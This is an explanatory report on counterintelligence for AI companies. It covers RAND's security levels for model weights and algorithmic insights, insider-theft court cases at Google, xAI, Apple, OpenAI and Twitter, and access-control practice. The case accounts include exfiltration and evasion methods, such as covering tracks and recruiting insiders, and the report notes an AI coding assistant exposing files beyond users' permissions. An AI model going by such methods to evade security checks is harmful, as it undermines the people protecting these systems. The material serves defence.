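# Protecting AI developers from espionage and theft: insider threat programmes, basic security practice and the reporting of unexplained events

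## What AI developers are protecting, and from whom

Counterintelligence is the work of finding and blocking attempts by outsiders, above all foreign states and competitors, to obtain an organisation's secrets. Companies that build advanced AI have reason to do it because a few of the things they own cost a great deal to make but very little to copy, and would be worth a lot to a rival or a foreign intelligence service. Counterintelligence risk management is the part of this work that a company can do itself. The company can decide which secrets matter most, work out who would want them and how they might get them, and direct its effort accordingly, though it cannot arrest spies or intercept a foreign service's messages.

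The main protections against espionage and theft are an insider threat programme, cyber hygiene and the reporting of unexplained events. An insider threat programme is a standing team and set of procedures for preventing, noticing and handling harm done by insiders. An insider is anyone with authorised access to the organisation's premises, systems or information, including contractors and senior staff. Cyber hygiene is routine security practice such as strong login methods, prompt patching (installing software makers' fixes for known flaws), managed devices and the removal of unused accounts.

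An unexplained event, or anomaly, is something that a person or a system detects, that has no known innocent cause, and that might mean an outsider has obtained access or information. For example, a stranger at a conference might use the internal name of an unreleased project, or an employee's account might open files while the employee is on a plane. Either could be harmless, but a company that records such events can compare them later. Some events are reported through alerts, which are signals from monitoring software that an activity departs from a rule or from the usual pattern. How seriously to take an alert depends a good deal on the base rate, which is how common the thing sought is in the population searched. Where very few employees intend to steal, most alerts about employees will concern honest people, even if the software is fairly accurate.

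### Weights, insights, code and plans

Model weights are the numbers learned in training that determine how an AI model behaves, and whoever copies them has the model. RAND (2024), an American non-profit research organisation, focused its report *Securing AI Model Weights* on them because they are the end product of everything that goes into training. A rival who wants to rebuild a model from scratch needs the data, the techniques and the compute (processing power). RAND cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief with the weights needs only enough compute to run the model and its architecture (its structure before training), which may be possible to infer from the weights. RAND put the running cost in 2024 at under half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that language models process. The *International AI Safety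 Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review written with guidance from over 100 experts, points out that malicious actors could strip the safeguards from stolen weights and would face none of the legal or commercial pressures that restrain the original developer.

Two properties of weights help a defender. They are large, running to terabytes for the biggest models, and hardly anyone needs to read them in full, since most work with a model only involves sending it inputs and looking at the outputs. A company can therefore keep the weights on a few servers behind a narrow software interface. Size alone gives little protection on a fast connection. A terabyte takes about 22 hours to send at 100 megabits a second, but only about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits a second. Size helps if the company limits or monitors what leaves the servers, because exfiltration (moving data out of an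 organisation without permission) then takes long enough, or increases traffic enough, for somebody to notice.

Algorithmic insights are techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to train, held in code, documents and people's heads. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended RAND's earlier work to cover them. They include new architectures, better ways of cleaning training data, methods applied after the main training run, and tricks that make a finished model cheaper to run or better at answering. According to the RAND team, the compute that language models needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved roughly every eight months between 2012 and 2023, which made the same hardware about 2.8 times (2^(12/8)) as effective each year. Training compute at the frontier also grew about fivefold a year, so effective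 compute multiplied by something like 14 annually. A rival that steals the techniques gets the 2.8-fold annual gain without paying for the research, though it still has to buy the hardware.

A stolen model is useful immediately but becomes outdated, whereas a stolen insight can improve every later model the thief trains, provided the thief has the compute, data and engineers to use it or can sell it to someone who does. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training a model on people's ratings of its answers. Anyone who had obtained it before publication could have made every language model they trained afterwards much more usable. Some insights stay valuable for years, but others are discovered independently within weeks, and a company has little reason to spend heavily on guarding those.

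Many insights are hard to guard because they are small. Participants in RAND's workshop remarked that the attention mechanism behind the transformer, the architecture on which modern language models rest, is compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. The researchers found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend, so a company cannot assume that its most important secrets are too large to leak this way. An insight is also more exposed if many engineers need it for their jobs, and outsiders can work out some insights from a product's behaviour. A single training recipe may exist in code, in an internal document and in its inventors' memories, and securing the code does not protect the other two copies.

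Code falls somewhere between weights and insights. A large training system runs to tens of thousands of lines, too many to memorise, but it fits easily on a memory stick, and unlike weights it has to be on many engineers' machines for them to work on it. Plans are a looser category that includes release dates, hardware purchases, research priorities and negotiating positions. RAND's definitions cover weights and techniques, so most plans fall outside both of its frameworks, even though they leak in much the same way as insights do. The boundary between plans and techniques is not always clear. When Brass-Gershovich and colleagues coded the workshop discussions, they counted knowledge of what does not work as part of an insight, but a list of abandoned research directions is about as close to a plan as to a technique.

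### The attackers

RAND sorts attackers into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, by the people, time, money and starting position behind an operation.

| Class | People | Time | Budget | Starting position | Typical operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited professional skill | Days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access | Hobbyists; untargeted attacks by better hackers |
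| OC2 | One broadly capable person | Weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal attack tools, no access | Professional hackers taking opportunities |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; for an insider, access to sensitive resources | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100 people from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover and other state resources | Leading state-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies |
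| OC5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of published work | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built over decades | The few top priorities of the most capable states |

RAND's operational capacity (OC) classes describe types of operation, and one country can mount several. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can each carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year but reserve OC5 operations for a handful of targets. A company's exposure therefore depends partly on how badly a state wants what the company has. RAND also assumed that the state is foreign and wants to stay hidden. A company is more exposed than the scale suggests if its own government is willing to use its powers against firms on its soil.

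OC3 includes both ten-person criminal teams and senior researchers who decide to steal, though such a researcher has almost no budget and perhaps no hacking skill. RAND put them in the same class because it judged that defending against each takes a comparable investment. The measures overlap only in part, so a company that has spent its money on keeping criminals out may have done little to guard against a researcher.

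### The routes

Some insiders act on their own, out of grievance, conviction or the hope of a better job, while others act because somebody recruited them. RAND lists payment, appeals to ideology, seduction and extortion as recruitment methods, drawing largely on the history of government espionage. Recruiters who use extortion often create the leverage themselves, by getting someone to do a small wrong thing and then threatening to expose it. A patient intelligence service can instead train its own agent to be a strong job candidate. In 2026, RAND added former employees as a risk for insights. They take what they know with them, and may not realise that some of it belongs to their old employer.

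Elicitation means drawing secrets out of someone through apparently innocent conversation. The questioner arranges the questions so that sharing feels natural, and the target never learns that anything happened. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think AI researchers are particularly vulnerable to it because their field values open discussion, conferences and dinners provide opportunities, and researchers are often unsure which details are publishable and which are protected.

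Outside intruders exploit unpatched software flaws, trick staff into giving up passwords, find exposed credentials, or come across a database that a configuration error has opened to the internet. Access to one machine often leads to access to others. Intruders can also get in through suppliers, using a vendor with access to the company's information, a piece of equipment, or one of the open-source components that most AI development depends on. RAND's experts think quite weak attackers can tamper with software components, whereas tampering with hardware usually takes physical access or a relationship with a manufacturer.

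Listening devices threaten insights far more than weights, because a microphone can pick up an idea discussed in a room but cannot extract terabytes of data. The best-known case is a carved Great Seal of the United States that the Soviet Union gave to the American embassy in Moscow in 1945. It held a passive microphone that American intelligence did not find until 1952. In 2004, Australian agents posing as aid workers renovated government offices in East Timor and planted devices in the cabinet room during negotiations over oil. Both examples come from diplomacy, and RAND's catalogue records nothing comparable at an AI company. One newer route is an internal coding assistant with access to the whole codebase, which can show users material they have no permission to open. Another is distillation, in which a rival copies some of a model's abilities by training its own model on answers from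 the public interface.

### RAND's security levels and the judgements behind them

Each of RAND's security levels corresponds to a class of attacker. A system at SL1 can probably stop amateurs (OC1), SL2 most opportunistic professionals, SL3 crime syndicates and insiders, and SL4 most standard operations by leading state institutions. RAND is more cautious about SL5, saying only that one could plausibly claim it would stop most OC5 operations. The 2024 levels apply to weights. The 2026 report has a parallel series for insights, ISL1 to ISL5, each of which adds measures to the corresponding level for weights. A company that thinks its weights are the likelier target may aim for different levels, such as SL4 for weights and ISL2 for insights.

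The levels also give a rough order for adopting security measures. Cyber hygiene makes up most of levels 1 and 2. RAND says its level 2 does not account for insiders, and counts them among the biggest risks to a system at that level. Both reports introduce an insider threat programme at level 3, and the 2024 benchmark for that level also includes a programme through which staff report security risks. The same benchmark calls for multiparty authorisation of sensitive actions involving weights. The simplest form is two-person authorisation, in which a second person must approve a sensitive action. The central principle for protecting insights is compartmentalisation, or dividing information so that each person can access only the parts their work needs. It begins as an informal habit at ISL2 and becomes a formal system at ISL3. The measures at ISL4 and ISL5 would change how a company works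 daily, and some may be impossible without government help.

All of this rests on what experts told RAND, which interviewed 32 people for its 2024 report, including fourteen senior staff from frontier AI companies, six government security specialists and two experts on insider threats. The researchers compiled 38 attack vectors (distinct methods of attack), nearly all with a real precedent, and scored how feasible each was for each class of attacker from 1 to 5. The score roughly represents how likely one operation is to succeed with that method against an average technology company with only basic security. Most experts commented on a minority of the vectors, and RAND describes the published scores as a centre of mass of opinion rather than a calculated average. RAND then assigned each security measure to the lowest level at which the attack it counters scored above 1.

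A score for one operation can understate the risk to a company that faces many. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p were 5%, a figure invented for illustration, the chance over twenty attempts would be about 64%. RAND makes the same point without the numbers.

For the 2026 report, RAND consulted 20 people, half at a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and half through written worksheets, and interviewed eight experts at more length. The catalogue grew to 44 attack vectors in nine categories. Thirty-eight came from the earlier work on weights, and the six new ones include former employees, elicitation, and surveillance from inside and outside a building. This time the experts gave yes-or-no ratings, which the researchers added up and converted to a five-point scale. A high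 score therefore mostly means that many of the experts thought an attack feasible, and is much weaker evidence of how often the attack would work.

Workshop participants consistently ranked human intelligence, meaning attacks that work by influencing people, as the top threat. Most relevant to counterintelligence, they rated human routes, along with weaknesses in the defender's own staff and procedures, as highly feasible for every class of attacker from OC1 (amateurs) to OC5. Amateurs do not run agents, but many of the routes that the experts thought open even to them, such as exposed passwords, former employees and simple deception, depend on the company's mistakes and require little skill from the attacker.

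The workshop ratings are expert judgements. Nobody measured how often bribery or elicitation succeeds against AI companies, and only three of the 20 participants had expertise in human intelligence attacks. Experts interviewed in 2024 gave widely varying opinions on the feasibility of human, physical and supply-chain attacks, though they agreed much more closely on ordinary hacking. They also agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk, which is consistent with the workshop's findings, but the two consultations are not fully independent because two of the researchers worked on both reports. The ratings date from the spring of 2025, and RAND had warned in 2024 that feasibility could change substantially. It seems reasonable to accept the general conclusion that a company which defends only its computers leaves easy routes open to attackers, but to put little trust in any particular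 score.

### The public record on stolen weights

There are almost no known thefts of model weights against which to check the experts' views. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented case as of December 2025, although there had been other breaches at leading AI companies, including one of Microsoft's email systems. RAND had written in 2024 that at least one of the most capable models of its time, and arguably two, had already leaked and could not be recovered, citing press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024. The two statements are compatible if a leak of weights does not count as a confirmed theft, but that distinction may matter little to a developer that has lost control of its weights.

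The absence of confirmed thefts is weak evidence that none have happened. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Copying a file also leaves the original in place, so the theft may go unnoticed. There is little sign that any theft has been confirmed since those interviews. In December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were exposed to Chinese and other state-sponsored hackers, with two unnamed people placing both companies at or just below RAND's level 3. *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*, Daily Sabah's account of that report, mentions no completed theft of weights.

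## How insiders took, or are accused of taking, AI secrets

Most of the public evidence about insiders at AI companies comes from American court cases. The best-documented cases concern chip designs, software, product plans and recorded conversations, and none is known to involve stolen weights. Most are about trade secrets, which in US federal law means information that has economic value because others do not know it and that its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep secret. Much of what follows is allegation. A jury has convicted one former Google engineer of theft, and a former OpenAI engineer awaits trial for eavesdropping. The other claims about AI companies come from civil lawsuits and are one party's account of what it thinks another did.

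### Linwei Ding at Google

Ding joined Google in 2019 as a software engineer, a job that gave him access to confidential information about the supercomputing data centres where Google trains and runs large AI models. Prosecutors alleged that he uploaded this material to a personal Google Cloud account from 21 May 2022 until 2 May 2023, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding*. The material covered Google's custom AI chips, its systems built on graphics processors, the software that makes thousands of chips work as one machine, and a custom network card. Counts of what he took vary with the unit and the stage of the case. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports more than 500 files, the 2025 indictment alleged more than 1,000, and the evidence at trial ran to more than 2,000 pages.

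During the same period, Ding was building a second career in China. Around June 2022 he was discussing becoming chief technology officer of a start-up there, and by early 2023 he had founded and was running his own AI company, according to San Jose Inside's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*. Prosecutors said he told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. They also said he told Google about neither company, and that an intern used his Google badge several times to make it look as if he was at the office while he was in China promoting his company. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the material to his own computer.

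Several of these actions left traces that Google could in principle have found, such as repeated uploads to a personal account, or a badge in use while its owner was abroad. It is less clear when Google noticed. Ding was still an employee in December 2023, nineteen months after the first upload, and prosecutors first charged him in March 2024. Google probably learned of the uploads around the time he left, since it is unlikely to have kept him on if it had known earlier.

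On 29 January 2026 the jury found Ding guilty on seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage. For economic espionage, prosecutors had to prove that he knew or intended that the theft would benefit the Chinese government. On 20 August the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out those seven convictions, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Chhabria ruled that no rational jury could have found it proven that Ding had this knowledge or intent during the months when he took the files. Ding applied to a Chinese government talent programme only in late 2023, after the uploads had ended.

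The theft convictions stood, and on 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than twelve months in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay more than $189,000. The standard range was zero to six months, which Chhabria thought too low for what he called a systematic and brazen theft. Ding's lawyers had asked for three months of home confinement. In October the United States imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities with ties to Ding (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). The sanctions are a government decision and do not prove any allegation left unproven at trial. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing.

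### Xuechen Li at xAI

The timeline is more precise in the case of Xuechen Li, a former engineer at Elon Musk's company xAI, but nearly all of it comes from xAI. According to the company's *Complaint* (2025), Li joined in February 2024 as one of its first 20 or so engineers, helped to train its Grok models, and had access to components across all its technology.

Li sold about $7 million of his xAI shares in two transactions in June and July 2025, and received the last of the money on 25 July. xAI alleges that on the same day he copied confidential files from his work laptop to personal storage. He allegedly renamed and compressed the files before uploading them, and deleted his browser history and system logs. He resigned on 28 July, having already accepted a job at OpenAI, and left on 1 August after signing a certificate that he had returned everything. xAI found the transfer on 11 August,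 17 days after the alleged copying and ten days after he left, in a routine review of logs from software meant to detect and prevent exfiltration. The software apparently recorded the transfer without blocking it, or else nobody acted on the record at the time.

Few of the warning signs would have stood out. Employees of a fast-growing company often sell shares when they can, and xAI had arranged the sales itself, partly in the hope of keeping him. His resignation three days after the money arrived was a stronger sign, but xAI says it relied on the signed certificate and let him leave without further investigation. It also lists background checks, security training, disk encryption and a dedicated security team among its precautions, but these would do little to stop a trusted engineer from copying files that his job allowed him to open.

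xAI says that Li, with his lawyer present, admitted in person and in a handwritten statement to taking files and covering his tracks. On 18 August he agreed to let investigators search his devices and accounts. The company alleges that he left several accounts off the list and had changed the password of the most important one on the day its demand letter arrived. His lawyer's answer was that Li did not remember the password or the other accounts. xAI sued on 28 August and obtained a restraining order against him. The law firm Beck Reed Riden describes the order, in Beck Reed Riden's *xAI files amended complaint against OpenAI*, as finding that xAI was likely to succeed on its trade secret claim. Judges make such findings early and on limited evidence, so this one falls well short of a verdict.

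In September 2025 xAI also sued OpenAI, alleging that it had hired at least eight xAI employees to obtain trade secrets and had targeted Li and another engineer, Jimmy Fraiture, for their access to source code, according to Bloomberg Government's *X.AI Escalates OpenAI Fight With New Trade Secrets Lawsuit* (2025). Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case in February 2026 and again on 15 June, the second time without leave to amend. She found that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to take anything, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026). She also held that asking a new hire about past work does not amount to encouraging theft, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). Her ruling concerned OpenAI's conduct and did not clear Li. It does suggest that new hires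 can pass on a good deal of know-how in ordinary conversation without giving their old employer a legal claim against the new one.

### Apple's claims against OpenAI

On 10 July 2026, Apple sued OpenAI, its hardware subsidiary io Products and two former Apple employees, Chang Liu and Tang Tan. The lawsuit is useful because Apple describes in some detail how people allegedly took secrets as they moved to an AI company. It adds little on the theft of AI techniques, because it is about consumer devices.

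Liu, an electrical engineer, left Apple for OpenAI in January 2026 after eight years. According to Mint's *What Apple accuses OpenAI of in explosive trade secret lawsuit*, Apple alleges that he kept his work laptop, discovered that a login bug still let him into internal systems, and downloaded dozens of confidential files while working for OpenAI. He also allegedly coached an Apple engineer interviewing at OpenAI on how to copy files without alerting the security team, and the two allegedly moved to a private messaging app to avoid detection. Information Age's *Apple sues OpenAI for allegedly stealing trade secrets* reports that Apple's evidence nevertheless includes messages from Liu on a former colleague's Apple laptop.

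Tan had worked at Apple for 24 years and is now OpenAI's chief hardware officer. Apple alleges that he sent himself supplier information before leaving, and later asked Apple employees to bring real components to job interviews. It also alleges that OpenAI circulated an internal Apple document on exit security and advised recruits on how to avoid scrutiny when they left, according to Anadolu Agency's *Could Apple’s lawsuit become OpenAI’s biggest legal threat?*. If that is true, Apple's departure checks were least effective against the people with the most reason to evade them.

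Apple says its inquiry began with Liu's departure and that it took its concerns to OpenAI in February. That means it found at least part of what it alleges within weeks, helped by an unreturned laptop that should have been an obvious warning sign. In August it claimed that at least 11 more former employees had kept or used its information, according to Law360's *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets*. With Liu and Tan, they would make up about 3% of the more than 400 former Apple employees at OpenAI, though Apple can only count the people it has found. OpenAI says it has no interest in other companies' trade secrets, and as of July no court had ruled that anyone stole anything.

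### Abdulrahman Alfozan at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026 OpenAI staff found an audio recorder, wrapped in toilet paper, in a USB port behind a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. They found it during a routine check, according to Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, a Romanian account of Financial Times reporting. Staff then installed a camera. On 5 October it filmed Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old engineer, entering the room and apparently checking behind the television, according to court papers cited in Kikar HaShabbat's *הסיפור שמסעיר את ארה"ב*. The same day he left a bag unattended in another room, and security staff found a similar recorder in it, along with his wallet and identity card. OpenAI referred the case to the FBI, which arrested him on 9 October. The company fired him that day.

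Alfozan is a Saudi citizen and a permanent resident of the United States. He joined OpenAI in July 2025 on $385,000 a year plus a $2.2 million share grant, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*. He could get into the conference room but was not authorised to attend the meetings there. He faces one charge, intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison, and has pleaded not guilty. Prosecutors have not charged him with espionage or stealing trade secrets.

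Prosecutors allege that he prepared for several weeks. Between 17 August and 16 September he allegedly used an AI productivity tool to find out where OpenAI staff met outside partners and which meetings were scheduled in one room that day. He also asked Codex, one of OpenAI's own tools, about the company's dealings with the Saudi communications ministry and with Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI firm. Prosecutors say he used his wife's chatbot account to research how to build a continuous recorder and encrypt its memory card, and installed the device on about 28 September. Security cameras had recorded him near the room eight times that month. Tom's Hardware's *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings* identifies the recorder's main part as a Seeed Xiao ESP32-S3, a small circuit board. If the allegations are right, some of the best warning signs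 were in the history of a workplace AI tool for about six weeks before anyone looked behind the television.

OpenAI's detection was probably slower than the two days between the alleged installation and the discovery suggest. According to The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says*, prosecutors said in a 23 November filing that Alfozan's computer held hundreds of audio files, including dozens of recordings of meetings or conversations at OpenAI throughout September. Antena 3 puts the total at more than 160 hours. If the filing is accurate, recording must have begun well before 28 September, either with another device or with the same one on earlier occasions.

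Prosecutors also described AI-generated transcripts sorted by date and content, uploads of some recordings to Dropbox, and a photograph of a confidential term sheet for a partnership with another company. According to Yeni Şafak's *Saudi OpenAI engineer arrested over 'covert recording device'*, OpenAI had said in October that it found no sign of improper access to weights, source code or customer data. Both accounts can be true, because recording a meeting doesn't require access to the systems that hold weights and code. RAND's examples of listening devices came from diplomacy, and this case, if prosecutors prove it, would be one from an AI company.

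Alfozan's Saudi contacts have drawn the most attention in the case. Prosecutors say that a member of the royal family urged him over WhatsApp to join a Saudi AI initiative, and that he agreed but would not leave until his shares vested. He was in touch with officials at the communications ministry, including the minister, and had a one-way ticket to Riyadh for 12 October. His wife and baby flew out the day after his arrest, on tickets that prosecutors said a Saudi military official had bought. Metz and Mekelburg, in *OpenAI staffer accused of planting recording device in office denied bail*, identified this official as a naval officer and a brother-in-law of Alfozan's wife. According to the same article, the defence's explanations were that immigration rules required his wife to leave by 12 October, that Alfozan had travelled to Saudi Arabia and back 20 times in five years, and that he was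 about to become an American citizen.

On 19 October Magistrate Judge Alex Tse refused bail, partly because the Saudi consulate had offered to put up the full bond, so Alfozan had little of his own to lose by fleeing. He was indicted on 27 October on the single interception charge. At a hearing in November Judge Chhabria, who had also tried Ding, questioned whether Alfozan should remain in custody unless the government disclosed evidence of something more serious. According to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*, prosecutors conceded the week before the 24 November bail hearing that they were "not aware of any" evidence that he had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted as a foreign government's agent. On 23 November they still opposed his release, writing that many of the recordings involved what may be trade secrets.

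Tse granted bail on 24 November, saying there was "no spy story" in the case before him. Alfozan must put up $500,000 of a $1 million bond, with three friends guaranteeing the rest, wear a location monitor, obey a curfew and stay in the Northern District of California. At the hearing, a prosecutor said investigators had found 540 recordings on one device, including dozens of OpenAI meetings, and trade-secret material on his computer. Possessing such material is a different offence from stealing it, and the charge had not changed. The trial is set for 20 January 2027, but the defence plans to seek a delay.

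Alfozan's lawyers say that he has no special or covert ties to the Saudi government, that he gave investigators access to his phone, and that he was an overly curious tinkerer with no worse intentions. Mere curiosity does not easily explain dozens of catalogued recordings, if the prosecution has described them accurately. The suggestion that he was working for Saudi Arabia is also weak, because it rests on contacts and timing, and the government concedes that it has no evidence of such an arrangement.

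### Saudi recruitment at Twitter

The closest earlier parallel is the case of two Twitter employees who passed information to Saudi Arabia in 2014 and 2015. They took users' personal data rather than AI secrets, so the case is useful mainly for showing how the recruiters worked. *Criminal Complaint*, by FBI agent Wu, describes an approach that began as ordinary business. Ahmad Abouammo managed Twitter's media partnerships in the Middle East. In April 2014 a public relations firm acting for the Saudi embassy asked Twitter for help verifying an account, and in June Abouammo arranged an office tour for a group of Saudi "entrepreneurs" that included a man who worked for a member of the royal court.

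The two met again in London that December. The official gave Abouammo a watch, which Abouammo later tried to sell for at least $20,000. Twitter required staff to report any gift worth more than $100. Within a week of the meeting, Abouammo looked up the email address of a prominent critic of the Saudi government. Over about the next 14 months, the official paid him at least $300,000, two-thirds of it through a relative's bank account in Beirut.

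Ali Alzabarah was an engineer who kept the site running, and an internal tool let him look up individual accounts. In May 2015 he flew to Washington for less than 12 hours to meet Saudi representatives. Between 21 May and 18 November he accessed the data of more than 6,000 users, about 5,700 of them in June. That volume alone should have been a warning sign, because he had no business reason to look up individual accounts. One morning he phoned the official at 9:17, opened a user's record at 9:18, and received a call back at 9:26.

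Twitter restricted access to user data after December 2015, the month Alzabarah left the company and California, which suggests that it learned of the problem around then, about a year after Abouammo's first lookup. The FBI did not interview Abouammo until October 2018, and Wu alleged that he produced a false invoice during the interview to explain one of the payments. Abouammo was found guilty in 2022 of spying for Saudi officials (AFP, *US judge orders engineer held without bail in OpenAI recording device case*, 2026), but Alzabarah left the country before prosecutors could charge him. Prosecutors cited Alzabarah's departure when they argued for keeping Alfozan in custody. The comparison has limits, because the Twitter complaint matched money and phone calls to particular lookups, and prosecutors have made no such evidence public against Alfozan.

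| Case | Access | What and how | Possible warning signs | What exposed it, and how soon | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding, Google | Engineer with access to data-centre designs and software | More than 2,000 pages, via a personal cloud account | Undisclosed roles in China; badge in use during his absence | Unclear; still employed 19 months after the first upload | Guilty of trade secret theft, appealing; espionage convictions overturned |
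| Li, xAI | Early engineer with access across the technology | Alleged copying of files to personal storage | Resignation three days after a large share sale | Log review after 17 days | Civil claim and restraining order; suit against OpenAI dismissed |
| Liu and Tan, Apple | Senior hardware staff | Alleged downloads after departure, supplier data, parts at interviews | Unreturned laptop; login that still worked | Apple's inquiry, within weeks of Liu's departure | Civil claim; no ruling as of July 2026 |
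| Alfozan, OpenAI | Engineer with no authorisation for the meetings | Alleged recording of dozens of meetings | Queries about rooms and Saudi meetings; repeated visits to the room | Routine check, two days after the alleged installation, though recordings go back further | On bail; not guilty plea to one interception charge |
| Abouammo and Alzabarah, Twitter | Staff able to open user records | Personal data of more than 6,000 users | Expensive gift; thousands of lookups with no work reason | Unclear; probably about a year | Abouammo guilty; Alzabarah left before charges |

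### Learning only from detected cases

These five cases show, for example, that a single engineer with ordinary access can copy designs for almost a year at one of the world's largest technology companies. Five cases are far too few to estimate how often insiders steal secrets. They are also a biased sample, because all of them were discovered and some kinds of theft are much easier to detect than others.

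A method's share of known thefts depends on how often companies detect it as well as how often it is used. Suppose, with invented figures, that there are 100 thefts, half by copying files and half by remembering information and repeating it. If companies detect 40% of the thefts by copying and 2% of those from memory, they will know of 20 of the first kind and one of the second. Copying would then make up about 95% of known thefts but only half of all thefts.

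In the real cases, people uploaded files, looked up records in a monitored system, kept a laptop or left a recorder in a room, all of which leave evidence. An engineer who memorises a training method and explains it to a new employer leaves almost none. Many AI insights are small enough to leak this way, so methods that don't appear in court records may matter more for AI companies than for most others.

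Detection times are biased too. The 17 days in Li's case and the two days in Alfozan's come from occasions when a check worked. Thefts that nobody has noticed yet are not counted, so the average detection time over known cases will be too short.

Even a detected theft may stay private. xAI says it held off suing while Li seemed to be cooperating, and went to court only after it found that he had withheld a password and several accounts. If he had handed them over, the case might never have become public. Companies that settle such matters quietly leave no court record, so the number of such cases is unknown.

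The company that receives a stolen method is unlikely to reveal the theft either. In older disputes, copying was sometimes visible in the product, as when one firm's software reproduced the bugs in another's code. Mondaq's *The Black Box Problem In AI Trade Secret Litigation* argues that a stolen training technique is much harder to trace in a finished model, because even the developers cannot fully explain how their models work. An AI company that does not detect a theft as it happens may therefore never discover it.

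Ding, Li and Liu all took material, or allegedly did, shortly before or after leaving their jobs. Insiders may typically behave this way, but departures also prompt employers to check, as Liu's did at Apple, and an employee who stays for years while passing secrets to someone else gives them no such reason to check. Several of the accused are foreign nationals, though Abouammo was an American citizen. There are too few cases to show that nationality predicts theft, and investigators may also look harder at people with foreign ties.

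The AI cases are even weaker evidence of state direction. The judge set aside Ding's espionage convictions, Alfozan is not charged with espionage, and xAI and Apple accuse a commercial rival. This lack of evidence could mean that most state attacks stay secret, as many of RAND's experts believed, or that states have so far recruited few insiders at AI companies.

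## Limiting who can reach weights, code and research ideas

Ding's and Li's jobs gave them access to the files that Ding took and Li allegedly took, so better defences against outsiders would not have stopped them. A company can reduce how many people have such access, and how much each of them can reach, by listing its assets, ranking them by the harm their loss would do, counting who can reach each one, and then cutting that number. It makes sense to do this before vetting or monitoring anyone, because people who give up access they did not need no longer have to be vetted or watched.

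### Listing and ranking the assets

A useful list of secrets has an entry for every copy of each one. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that copies of a technique collect in notebooks on personal devices, email attachments, chat logs, shared documents, abandoned branches of code, and drafts of papers and grant applications. If a company lists a training recipe only under its code repository, it will probably protect the repository and overlook copies elsewhere, such as in slides.

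A rough measure of the commercial harm from losing a secret is what a rival would gain from it each month, multiplied by the number of months before the rival would have worked it out anyway. Suppose one trick would save a rival $10 million a month but others will discover it within three months, while a second would save $4 million a month and stay unknown for two years. Losing the first would do $30 million of harm and losing the second $96 million, so the second deserves more protection even though it saves less each month. A technique that works across many kinds of model should also rank above one that only suits the company's own hardware.

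Commercial loss is only part of the harm that theft can cause. Methods applied after the main training run are often cheap to use, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that small teams could apply them to publicly available models, including for dangerous purposes. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* argues that companies bear only a fraction of the damage that a compromised AI system could do, so ranking assets by commercial loss will tend to put dangerous techniques too low. The RAND team did not try to estimate the harm from particular thefts, and a company's own estimates will be guesses. Sorting assets into three or four tiers is probably as precise as those estimates allow.

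How easy a secret is to steal belongs in a separate column, because it affects the choice of controls but not the secret's value.

### Counting who has access

A count of who has access can start with the official permission list, but that list alone usually gives too low a number. The count should also include server administrators, anyone who can edit the permission list, people who handle backups, suppliers with access, automated accounts whose passwords several engineers know, and AI tools.

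Comparing who has access with who uses it shows which permissions a company can remove with little disruption. If 400 people can open a repository and only 60 have done so in the past three months (again invented figures), the company can remove access for most of the other 340 and restore it for the few who ask. How far a company can cut access depends on the asset. RAND observed that far more people need to know a model's architecture than need its weights, since researchers use the architecture to improve the model and engineers use it to make the model run efficiently. A company might be able to limit the ability to copy the weights to a handful of people, but it would struggle to restrict knowledge of the architecture to so few.

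### Least privilege

Least privilege means giving each account only the permissions that its current work requires. At ISL2, RAND's second level for protecting insights, a company grants permissions by role, such as data engineer. At ISL3, permissions also depend on the person's project, their location and the condition of their device. Administrators at that level must request special permissions for a stated task, and the system withdraws them after a set period.

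Automatic withdrawal of access matters because permissions otherwise accumulate. People keep their old access when they change projects, and nobody complains about having too much. Managers also tend to add newcomers to a broad group because working out the exact permissions takes longer. Software can help find the excess. OpenAI uses AI models to look for excessive permissions and unintended connections between its own systems, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* (2026). This is the company's own description, and it includes no figures for how much excess access the models found or how much OpenAI removed.

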